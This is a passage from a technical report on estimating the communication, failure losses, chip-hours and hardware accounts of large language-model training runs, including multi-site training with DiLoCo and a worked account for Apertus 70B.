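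In this example, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section trains on 1,024 chips with 64 replicas, and each training step covers 4 million tokens. Each replica processes 62,500 of those tokens in 32 smaller pieces, called microbatches. The table shows what one chip sends during a step.

| Kind of parallelism | What a chip sends | How often | Amount per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 17 GB |
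| Tensor | Partial results of each layer, and their gradients | Four times per layer for each microbatch | 41 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations to the next stage, gradients to the previous one | Once each way for each microbatch | Up to 2 GB |
| Context | Attention values for its piece of the text | In every layer | Not used here |
| Expert | Tokens to their experts, and the results back | Four times per layer for each microbatch | Not used here |

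The 17 GB comes from an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers held on different chips and gives every chip the total. In the common ring version with R replicas, each chip cuts its gradients into R slices. The chips pass partial sums around the ring until each holds one finished slice, then pass the finished slices around. Each stage takes R − 1 transfers of one slice, so a chip sends 2(R − 1)/R times the size of its gradients. That factor is always below 2, regardless of the number of replicas. Each chip in the example holds a sixteenth of the model. The 16-bit gradients for that share take up 8.75 GB, so the chip sends 17.2 GB. This takes 0.34 seconds over a network connection of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second.

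Sharding only the optimizer values doesn't change how much data the chips send, because in the second half of the exchange they share updated weights instead of summed gradients. With full sharding, they send at least 50% more, because they fetch the weights for both the forward and the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism sends more data than exchanging gradients does. In *Tale of Two Cs*, Pati, Aga and colleagues count four all-reduces in every layer, each covering all the numbers that represent the tokens. With a width of 8,192, ten layers per pipeline stage and two chips sharing each layer, these all-reduces come to 41 GB per chip.

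The all-reduces require very little arithmetic. Adding up 70 billion gradients across 64 replicas takes 4.4 trillion additions, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁸ model operations in the step. Some network switches can do these additions as the data pass through. In that case, neither the model's operation count nor a measurement on the chips includes them, but they are less than a thousandth of a percent of the step's operations.

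### Which communication costs time

Chips can send data while they calculate, so communication lengthens a run only when it doesn't overlap with calculation. Fernandez and colleagues call this non-overlapping part exposed communication.

Gradient communication is relatively easy to overlap with computation. During the backward pass, chips can exchange one layer's gradients while calculating those of the layer before it. The example allows less overlap because gradients accumulate over 32 microbatches, and the totals are ready only during the last backward pass, which takes about 0.07 seconds. Some of the 0.34 seconds of communication will probably not overlap with computation.

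Tensor-parallel exchanges are harder to overlap with computation, since the next calculation usually needs their result. Sending the example's 41 GB over the 400-gigabit network would delay each step by about 0.8 seconds. The connections between H100s in one server carry 900 GB per second, counting both directions, and would reduce the delay to about 0.09 seconds. Links between distant sites are slower than either.

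How much communication time a developer should add to its estimate depends on what its utilization figure covers. Each chip's share of the step is 1.64 × 10¹⁵ model operations, which takes 4.1 seconds at an MFU of 40%. If the developer measured that 40% over whole steps, the 4.1 seconds already include any exposed communication. If it measured only the calculations, exposing all the gradient traffic would lengthen the step to 4.5 seconds and lower the MFU to 37%.

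### Idle pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle at both ends of a step. With eight stages, the last has nothing to do until the first microbatch has passed through the other seven, and at the end the stages run out of work one by one. If all stages take equally long, p stages and m microbatches leave each chip idle for this share of the step:

Idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, idle time is 7/39 of the total time, or 18%. Engineers also quote the same idle time as a fraction of working time, which gives 7/32, or 22%.

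An MFU of 40% measured over whole steps also includes this wait. The chips work for 3.4 of the 4.1 seconds, at 49% of their peak speed, so deducting 18% from the 40% would count the idle time twice. The deduction is right only if the 40% covers working time alone, in which case the step lasts 5.1 seconds and the MFU over the whole step is 33%.

The share of the step that chips spend idle depends heavily on the number of microbatches. With 32 microbatches, each contains about 2,000 tokens. If the replicas processed the previous section's 4,096-token texts one at a time, there would be about 16 microbatches, and the chips would be idle for 30% of the step.

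### Traffic between experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, chips send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then collect the results. NVIDIA gives the amount that a chip sends in each exchange:

Numbers sent = T × K × d × (E − 1)/E

T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts each token uses, d the model's width and E the number of chips that share the experts. The forward pass has two exchanges per layer, and the backward pass repeats them.

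Suppose a chip holds 4,096 tokens, the width is 7,000 and each token uses eight experts spread over 64 chips. The four exchanges move 1.8 GB in 16-bit format, which takes 36 milliseconds at 50 GB per second. If each token uses 600 million parameters in the layer, roughly as in DeepSeek-V3, the arithmetic takes 37 milliseconds on an H100 at 40% of its peak. If communication and arithmetic did not overlap, the chips would spend about half their time on communication. NVIDIA puts communication at up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time before optimization.

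DeepSeek avoided most of that overhead. It limited each token to four servers, so a token crosses the slower network between servers at most four times, and chips inside each server pass it on to its experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, connections within a server were 3.2 times as fast as those between servers, so each token could use 13 experts, rather than V3's eight, with the same communication overhead. DeepSeek also fed microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, so chips could exchange tokens for one microbatch while calculating another. This required a second copy of the parameters, though *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the two-way feeding later proved unnecessary.

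Hiding the communication also took computing hardware. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data. Chip-hours count all 132 units, but those 20 do none of the model's operations, so MFU can't exceed 85% while they are reserved, even if the other 112 are always busy.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding expert communication completely behind computation. For each token sent to an expert, the chips perform 6 × d × w FLOP, where w is the expert's internal width. They also send 3 × d bytes, because each number takes one byte on the way out (8-bit format) and two on the way back (16-bit). The ratio is 2w FLOP per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. If a chip's peak speed divided by its network bandwidth is no higher than that, the computation lasts long enough to cover the communication.

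An H100 at its 8-bit peak would need 322 GB per second to meet this condition. The links inside a server are fast enough, but a 400-gigabit network provides less than a sixth of that bandwidth. Real chips run below their peak, which makes the condition easier to meet, and software can also run the transfers during the attention computation.

The volume of data does not reliably predict how long an exchange takes. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training on Aurora, a supercomputer whose Intel chips each consist of two GPU tiles. Sending every token to all 12 tiles in an expert group was faster there than sending each token only where it was needed. By the formula above, this moves about 1.5 times as much data, but the regular pattern suited the communication software better.

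### The same operations, more chip-hours

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, directly measured what the operation count leaves out. They trained models with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts and sent each token to just one, so adding experts barely changed the number of active parameters. They then compared runs with the same model size, languages and number of training tokens, and therefore the same 6ND.

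| Experts | Chip-hours relative to one expert (median) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 1.69 |

Mean MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. The 100 comparisons make the pattern convincing for this software, but the models were small, with 93 million to 590 million active parameters, and the team had not tuned the code for speed. Dag and colleagues attribute the losses to their implementation rather than to a limit of the architecture, so the 1.69 figure can't serve as a correction factor for other models.

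Communication is only part of the reason such models run slowly. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Choosing experts and rearranging tokens adds about 9% to a layer's time even after optimization. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the chips that hold the less busy experts have to wait. Splitting the work into many small calculations leaves chips idle too, because the server's main processor has to launch each one.

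### Losses from adding chips

Fernandez and colleagues measured the 37% loss in speed per chip between 128 and 2,048 H100s cited in the first section. They gave every chip the same amount of work and used only sharded data parallelism. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53%, which would recover nearly all of the loss if both figures start from the same setup. Much of the loss therefore came from how they divided the model.

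Dividing a fixed 32 texts per step among 256 chips instead of 16 cut MFU from 40% to under 15%, even with the best layout found at each size, so the same operations would need at least 2.7 times as many chip-hours. MFU was also lower on faster chips, at 41% on H100s compared with 60% on A100s, because calculation had sped up much more than communication.

These tests are from 2024 and lasted 60 steps each, but newer runs had similar losses. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. Going from 128 to 480 Nvidia B200s lowered throughput, apparently measured per chip, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, a loss of 22%. The engineers had to change how they sharded the model to recover the speed.

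Vooturi and colleagues lost much less on Aurora. Their 220-billion-parameter model kept about 90% of its speed per chip as they scaled from 384 to 12,288 tiles. The batch grew with the number of tiles, so each tile still had plenty of work. Forcing the experts to share tokens equally gave a similar scaling curve, which suggests that uneven routing didn't cause the remaining loss. The 90% is relative to the smallest run and doesn't show how efficiently that run used its hardware.

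Carrying over a utilization figure from a small test could therefore understate the chip-hours by anything from a tenth to well over half.

### Failures and restarts

Because the chips work in step, a fault in one can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, 47 of them planned and 419 unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Faulty GPUs caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 35, or 8.4%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error.

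Meta nevertheless kept effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, above 90%. *MoFa* (2025) divides the rest into starting up, recovering from failures and saving progress. On 16,384 chips, a 10% loss over 54 days would be 2.1 million chip-hours.

If a developer measured MFU only during normal steps, multiplying it by the effective training time gives the MFU for the whole run. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's MFU of 38–43% times an effective training time of 90% gives 34–39%. This is very close to the 35–39% calculated earlier from total chip-hours, so interruptions could explain most of the gap between that figure and Meta's.

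*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% effective training time for a three-month run on 9,600 chips. The system replaced suspect machines quickly, without first finding the exact fault. The paper also cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for Llama 3, but that interval is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours, and those with hardware causes came about every four hours.

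Failure rates vary too much for a single rate to suit every cluster. The table combines these runs with a figure from Meta for jobs on 1,024 chips, which *TrainMover* (2024) cites.

| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024-chip jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Lablup, all abnormal endings | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, unexpected interruptions | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
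| ByteDance, all incidents in the three-month run | 9,600 | About 12 hours | About 118,000 |

The rates differ partly because the sources counted different events. ByteDance's incidents include restarts to install new code, and Lablup's endings include some that operators initiated. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an example rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which is close to the Llama rate. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes at that rate, and every five minutes at the rate for Meta's smaller jobs.

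After a failure, the chips reload the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the training state, and repeat the steps since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. A standard formula gives the best interval between saves as the square root of 2 × (time to save) × (average time between failures). For the main phase of Solar Open's training, Lablup estimated 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes. By the same calculation, saving and repeated work took up 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval.

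Failures caused more loss than that 2.2%. Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 abnormal endings wasted 22.6 hours of work. Reloading took 33 minutes on average, which adds roughly 13 hours, or 1%. No full-size job was running for a further 3.4% of the observation period. Together these losses come to about 6%.

Reloading would become the main problem on much larger clusters. If a failure came every 30 minutes, a cluster that took 33 minutes to reload would hardly train at all. ByteDance's software could save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, and it kept spare machines ready to replace any that failed.

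The repeated steps should be left out of the model operations, even though they are real arithmetic, because nothing in the final model comes from the lost attempt. They most resemble the abandoned versions that the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude. A developer that calculates D from the dataset leaves them out automatically, but one that adds up every token in its training logs includes them. The log total also includes any steps that engineers deliberately reran, as ByteDance's engineers did to check that new code gave the same results.

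### Slow chips and spare chips

Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Lablup cites a study of production clusters in which slow workers, called stragglers, affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours. The main causes were uneven pipeline stages and pauses in the software; faulty hardware contributed less. Throughput for Llama 3.1 405B also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

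The 10.4% lost to stragglers is larger than the total loss from failures at Lablup or ByteDance, but it doesn't reduce effective training time, because a slow step still counts as useful. Stragglers do lower MFU, so a developer that has measured MFU over the whole run should not deduct for them separately.

A job can also hang, which *Mycroft* (2025) classes as a gray failure because training stops without an obvious alert. Wan and colleagues report that hangs made up about 10% of incidents on ByteDance's platform, and that standard software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. All the reserved chips sit idle during that wait, so it should count toward chip-hours but not toward effective training time.

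Utilization can also rise during a run. ByteDance engineers kept improving the code, and MFU reached 1.25 times its initial value in the three-month run and 1.58 times in a one-month run with a mixture-of-experts model. Applying the first week's MFU to all of either run would considerably understate the number of operations performed.

An account of training hardware should list spare chips separately. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in training, or 5%. ByteDance planned for four spare machines in a job with 1,024, about 0.4%. When ByteDance couldn't tell which machine in a pipeline group was faulty, it removed all eight, although usually only one or two had a problem. If spare or removed machines do other work, as they sometimes did at Lablup, counting all their hours toward the training run would overstate its hardware use.

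These losses add up even when each is small. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on a trillion tokens at 40% MFU, with 95% effective training time and 16 spare chips reserved throughout. Useful training takes 295,000 chip-hours, lost time raises this to 310,000, and the spares raise it to 315,000. The model operations total 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying all 315,000 chip-hours by 40% of peak speed would give 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 7% too high.

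## Adding up a run spread over several sites

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model can fit only 512 of its 1,024 chips in one data center and puts the rest in a second, connected to the first by a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Each site holds 32 of the 64 replicas and processes half of each step's 4 million tokens, so the calculations still take 4.1 seconds.

In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas have to combine their gradients before every optimizer step. Each site can add up its own gradients over its fast internal network, but must then exchange the result with the other site. The 16-bit gradients take up 140 GB and the link carries 1.25 GB per second, so one exchange takes 112 seconds. A step would last 116 seconds instead of 4.1, and the chips would sit idle for 96% of the time. Even if the exchange overlapped perfectly with the calculations, the sites would need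 a link of about 270 gigabits per second to finish it within 4.1 seconds.

### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training avoids this by letting each site work alone for many training steps. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", described the method that several later systems build on. Each round of the method has five steps.

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
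2. Each site trains its own replica for a fixed number of steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer (the inner optimizer).
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. All the sites load the result and begin the next round.

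Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so averaging the two replicas would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In the team's tests, this worked much better than simple averaging.

Douillard and colleagues usually had the sites exchange updates every 500 steps. In the two-site example, 500 steps take 34 minutes, so a 112-second exchange adds about 5% to the running time. Longer gaps reduce communication further but make the model slightly worse. Increasing the gap from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%.

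*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes most of the remaining delay. Sites exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data are in transit, and shorten each number in the update to 4 bits. In the two-site example, a 4-bit update would be 35 GB, and sending it over 34 minutes would take about 0.14 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the link's capacity. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, the method exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism, and both reached the same loss (the average prediction error).

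Sites that exchange updates on a fixed schedule still have to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a system in which groups of chips, called learners, never wait for one another. A central synchronizer collects updates from the learners that are ready, allows a short grace period for others, and gives more weight to updates from learners that have processed more tokens.

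The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that continues without failed chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under simulated failures scored 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7 with data parallelism. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second.

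### Memory, operations and chip-hours

Each site normally needs a complete copy of the model, because sharding one copy across the slow link between sites would bring back heavy traffic at every step. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which each participant gets only some of the layers.

A DiLoCo site also keeps two things in memory for the outer optimizer, the weights from the last exchange and the momentum, at 4 bytes per parameter each. These 8 bytes add 50% to the 16 bytes per parameter that this report counts for ordinary training. The *Streaming DiLoCo* paper gives the increase as 66% because it starts from 12 bytes.

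This outer state can stay in the servers' main memory most of the time. If the sites exchange three layers at a time, a 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers needs only about 2% more memory on the chips. Google's decoupled system keeps the outer state on the synchronizer, which runs on servers without training chips. Those servers belong in the hardware account even though they do almost none of the arithmetic.

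The table gives totals for training the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at two sites, with an MFU of 40% between exchanges. It assumes that each site fully shards its training state and that the chips are idle during exchanges. It leaves out failures and spare chips.

| | Each site | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 512 | 1,024 |
| Tokens | 500 billion | 1 trillion |
| Model operations (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
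| Chip-hours | 155,500 | 311,000 |
| Training state | 1.12 TB | 2.24 TB |
| Outer state | 0.56 TB | 1.12 TB |

The model operations are the same as they would be at one site, and the outer optimizer adds only a few billionths to the arithmetic. The chip-hours include about 16,000 spent waiting for exchanges. The run also stores two copies of the training state, where a single site would need only one.

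The developer should add up the tokens that each site actually processed and apply 6ND to the sum. The most obvious mistake is to apply 6ND to the full dataset at each site, which would double the total for a two-site run. In a decoupled system, faster learners complete more steps, so multiplying the number of steps by the number of sites gives the wrong total. If the sites use different chips, the developer should list their chip-hours separately.

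Sites may also share training done before the run was split among them. In the main DiLoCo experiment, the team trained one model for 24,000 steps, then made eight copies and trained each for another 64,000. The total is 24,000 + 8 × 64,000, or 536,000 steps. Adding up the full history of each copy would give 704,000, which is 31% too high because it counts the first 24,000 steps eight times. For regulation, compute has to be totalled over the whole run, because counting each site separately can miss the total.

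### Why equal operations can produce different models

Two runs with the same total number of operations won't necessarily produce equally good models. The DiLoCo paper compares four ways of continuing to train the same 150-million-parameter model, three of which used eight times as much compute as the baseline.

| Method | Compute | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
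| Batches eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

When a model is trained for eight times as many steps, each step builds on the ones before it, whereas DiLoCo's replicas work in parallel and can't learn from one another until the end of the round. Douillard and colleagues attribute the lower efficiency to the outer update behaving as if its batch were too large. DiLoCo still did better than ordinary training with larger batches.

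More replicas brought diminishing returns. With the same number of steps per replica, going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much compute after the split but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of model size. For each model size, they kept the total number of tokens the same, so adding replicas divided the work without increasing it. The replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows each model's loss and how it compares with ordinary data-parallel training.

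| Parameters | Data parallelism | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 (+0.7%) | 3.554 (+2.0%) | 3.621 (+3.9%) |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 (+0.2%) | 2.673 (+0.7%) | 2.698 (+1.7%) |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 (−0.1%) | 2.332 (+0.3%) | 2.351 (+1.1%) |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 (−0.2%) | 2.096 (+0.3%) | Not tested |

The penalty for splitting the work shrank as the models grew, and two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training at the larger sizes. That advantage seems to come from the outer optimizer. When Charles and colleagues used it with a single replica, the 10-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.086, the same as with two.

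### Converting the total to single-site compute

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. For ordinary data-parallel training, Charles and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute was 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Combining the two gives the share of the compute that a single site would need to reach the same loss:

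Single-site share = (single-site loss / multi-site loss)²¹

The run that trained the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas used 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single site could have reached the same loss with (2.326/2.351)²¹, or 80%, of that compute, which is about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The share is 45% for the 35-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 94% for the 10-billion-parameter model with four.

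These percentages are rough. The fitted curve predicts a lower loss than the 10-billion-parameter model reached, and a slope based only on the two largest models (4 and 10 billion parameters) would lower that model's figure from 94% to 92%. The choice of baseline matters more. If the single site also used the outer optimizer, it would need 74% of the compute, not 80%, to match the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas.

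The plain sum avoids these problems. A developer can calculate it from each site's records, and it doesn't change when someone publishes a better scaling law. It also counts all runs the same way. The single-site runs with larger batches and with more steps differed from each other by more than either differed from DiLoCo, yet nobody discounts a single-site total because the developer chose a less efficient batch size.

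The case for also reporting the single-site equivalent is strongest when readers use compute to estimate capability. In the 64-replica experiment, the summed compute grew substantially with almost no improvement in the model. Someone comparing that run with an eight-replica run by operation count alone would expect a much larger difference between the models.

The main figure should therefore be the plain sum. Any single-site equivalent should go on a separate line that names the baseline and the scaling law. For a large model trained at two to four sites with frequent exchanges, the adjustment is probably too small and uncertain to be worth making. It matters more for dozens of replicas, but Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight, so the developer would need its own measurements.

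### Training over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining a 10-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens in 42 days over ordinary internet connections. Thirty providers contributed servers with eight H100s each, and up to 14 servers took part at once. The servers exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. The distance between them clearly affected efficiency.

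| Location of the servers | Median exchange time | Time not spent communicating | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The 6ND formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1. At an MFU of 36%, that takes about 47,000 chip-hours, or somewhat more if attention is included. Multiplying the maximum of 112 chips by 42 days gives 113,000 chip-hours, but this overstates the total because the run began with four servers and grew over time. Some chip-hours were also spent waiting, as the other servers paused for 30–60 minutes while a new one downloaded the model. After losing four of twelve servers at once, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

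*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants, called peers, usually had eight Nvidia B200s each. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, compressed more than 146-fold.

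Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, which is the share of time not spent communicating and should not be used as MFU in the hardware formula. In each 20-minute period, a peer processed 11.8 million tokens. For a peer with eight chips, that is about 530 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or roughly a quarter of a B200's 16-bit peak, so multiplying the peak by 94.5% would overstate the operations about fourfold.

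In each round, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates, but a validator selected updates from an average of only 16.9 to apply to the model. If the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only the accepted updates, the peers performed about 44% more operations than the 4.8 × 10²³ figure includes. The chip-hours spent on rejected updates belong in the hardware account.

It is less clear whether the extra operations belong in the training-compute figure. A rejected update resembles an abandoned version of the model, which the European Commission excludes. But if the validator needed the extra updates to choose the best ones, they are closer to discarded synthetic data, which the Commission counts. Listing accepted and rejected work separately would let readers apply either rule.

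The benchmark results suggest that splitting the work did not seriously harm the model's performance. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of low-communication training.

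### Reinforcement learning at many sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the machines only generate answers and don't need to exchange gradients. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in *INTELLECT-2*. Trusted central servers updated the model, while volunteers around the world generated answers, some on consumer graphics cards. The volunteers' machines used slightly outdated weights, so they could keep working while new ones were being sent.

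The volunteers' machines supplied most of the computing power, so counting only the central servers would miss most of the hardware. The volunteers' share of the operations could be smaller than their share of the chip time, because their machines generated tokens, which takes this model 64 billion FLOP each, while the central servers trained on them, which takes 192 billion. The central servers usually discarded answers generated with weights that were too old, so a full count also requires the number of tokens in those answers.

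The project also had validators run the model over submitted answers to check that volunteers had used the right weights. Checking a token takes about as many operations as generating it but can take much less chip time, because the validators processed each answer's tokens in parallel and could work up to 100 times faster. Checking protects the run from faulty or dishonest answers but doesn't train the model, so it should have its own line.

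Each volunteer needed a full copy of the weights, which takes up 64 GB in 16-bit format. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a similar system for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that both systems send every worker the complete model. *AuroraRL* (2026) reduces this traffic by sending only the weights that changed, about 1% per step.

### Company runs and the frontier

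According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), large companies spread training over several data centers because the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. The paper calls a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites and "decentralised" if it relies on community contributors without central coordination.

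According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The distances between the sites are not public. Two buildings with a fast fibre connection could use ordinary data parallelism, and the plain sum would then need no adjustment. Sites with slower links might have to exchange updates less often, and outsiders would need to know the frequency of these exchanges to estimate a single-site equivalent.

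The published training runs conducted over the internet are much smaller than frontier runs. Even Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 80 times as many operations as Covenant-72B and more than 600 times as many as INTELLECT-1. If training compute has continued to grow four- to five-fold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would take more than 1,000 times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

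## Writing a full hardware account of one run

An operation count leaves out most of what a developer has to buy, rent or power. A hardware account adds those items and states whether each value is measured, derived or assumed. Measured values come from a log, a meter or an equipment list, and derived values are calculated from them. Assumed values come from a specification sheet, another run or somebody's judgement. If a value is unknown, the account should say so, because readers may take a missing line for a zero.

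### The account for Apertus 70B

The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus 70B in 2025 on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The model's developers published far more about the hardware than most do. The run used Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a GPU and a CPU in one module. The table covers only pretraining and draws on *Apertus* and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

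| Line | Apertus 70B | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model operations | 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Derived |
| Peak number of chips | 4,096 | Measured |
| Chip-hours, productive | 5.8 million | Derived from tokens and speed |
| Chip-hours, recorded | About 6 million | Measured |
| Chip-hours, lost or idle | Unknown | – |
| Memory installed on the chips | 393 terabytes (TB) | Derived from Nvidia's 96 GB per chip |
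| Memory needed, one training state | 1.4 TB | Derived |
| Smallest set of chips that could train it | 32 | Measured |
| Host servers | 1,024, plus an unknown number of spares | Derived from four chips per server |
| Network | 200 gigabits per second per chip; switches unknown | Measured |
| Storage for the training text | 63 TB | Measured |
| Power per module | 560 watts | Assumed |
| Energy used by the modules | 3.4–5.0 gigawatt-hours (GWh) | Derived from the assumed power |
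| Energy used by the whole facility | Unknown | – |
| Emissions from electricity | Low, but no figure | – |
| Emissions from manufacturing | Unknown | – |

The memory line needs adjusting because Apertus used the AdEMAMix optimizer, which keeps three running averages per parameter where Adam keeps two. That raises the training state from 16 bytes per parameter to 20, or 1.4 TB for 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports checkpoints of about 1.2 TB for the 70B version of the model's successor, roughly 90% of it optimizer values. This fits the calculation, which gives 1.26 TB and 89% without gradients. The run used more than 1.4 TB in total because it held many replicas, and the amount depends on how the team sharded them. Thirty-two chips had enough memory to train the model, but at the same speed per chip they would have needed about 20 years.

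Alps serves many other projects, so the account should list only the storage that Apertus used, for checkpoints as well as the training text. The team saved a 1.26 TB checkpoint every 250 steps over about 1.1 million steps. That would add up to some 5.5 petabytes written, though the team didn't have to keep every checkpoint. Coles and colleagues also found that other users' traffic on the shared disks slowed training unpredictably until the team moved the training text to solid-state drives.

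The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model would need a separate account. That account would include about 9,500 chip-hours spent on 300 billion tokens of 8-bit training, which the team discarded after the model's error rose sharply.

### Recorded hours and reserved hours

The team measured 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million chip-hours. The recorded total of 6 million is only slightly higher, and *Apertus* warns that this total is too low because it leaves out loading the model, failures, downtime and early performance problems.

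The team also estimated that, once the system was working properly, the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips with such overheads, or 8.8 million chip-hours. On that estimate, about a third of the reserved time is not spent on training. Meta and ByteDance reported much smaller losses, but experience with the successor supports the estimate. *Apertus 1.5* reports that startup, checkpoints and stalls cut the 70B model's effective speed to roughly 30% below its sustained speed.

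The 90-day figure is a plan, so it can't fill the line for lost hours in the actual run. Multiplying the peak number of chips by the elapsed time wouldn't work either, because the run started on 2,048 chips and moved to 4,096 only after 4.4 trillion tokens. Some delays had nothing to do with computing, such as a storm that interrupted the supply of cooling water from the lake.

The gap is wider for a whole project. The logged production runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million chip-hours, while CSCS allocated 9 million over the project's duration. The logged total excludes post-training, evaluation and experiments, so the difference isn't all waste.

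### From chips to power

Epoch AI estimates the power needed for a training run with a simple formula:

Power = number of chips × power per chip × server factor × facility factor

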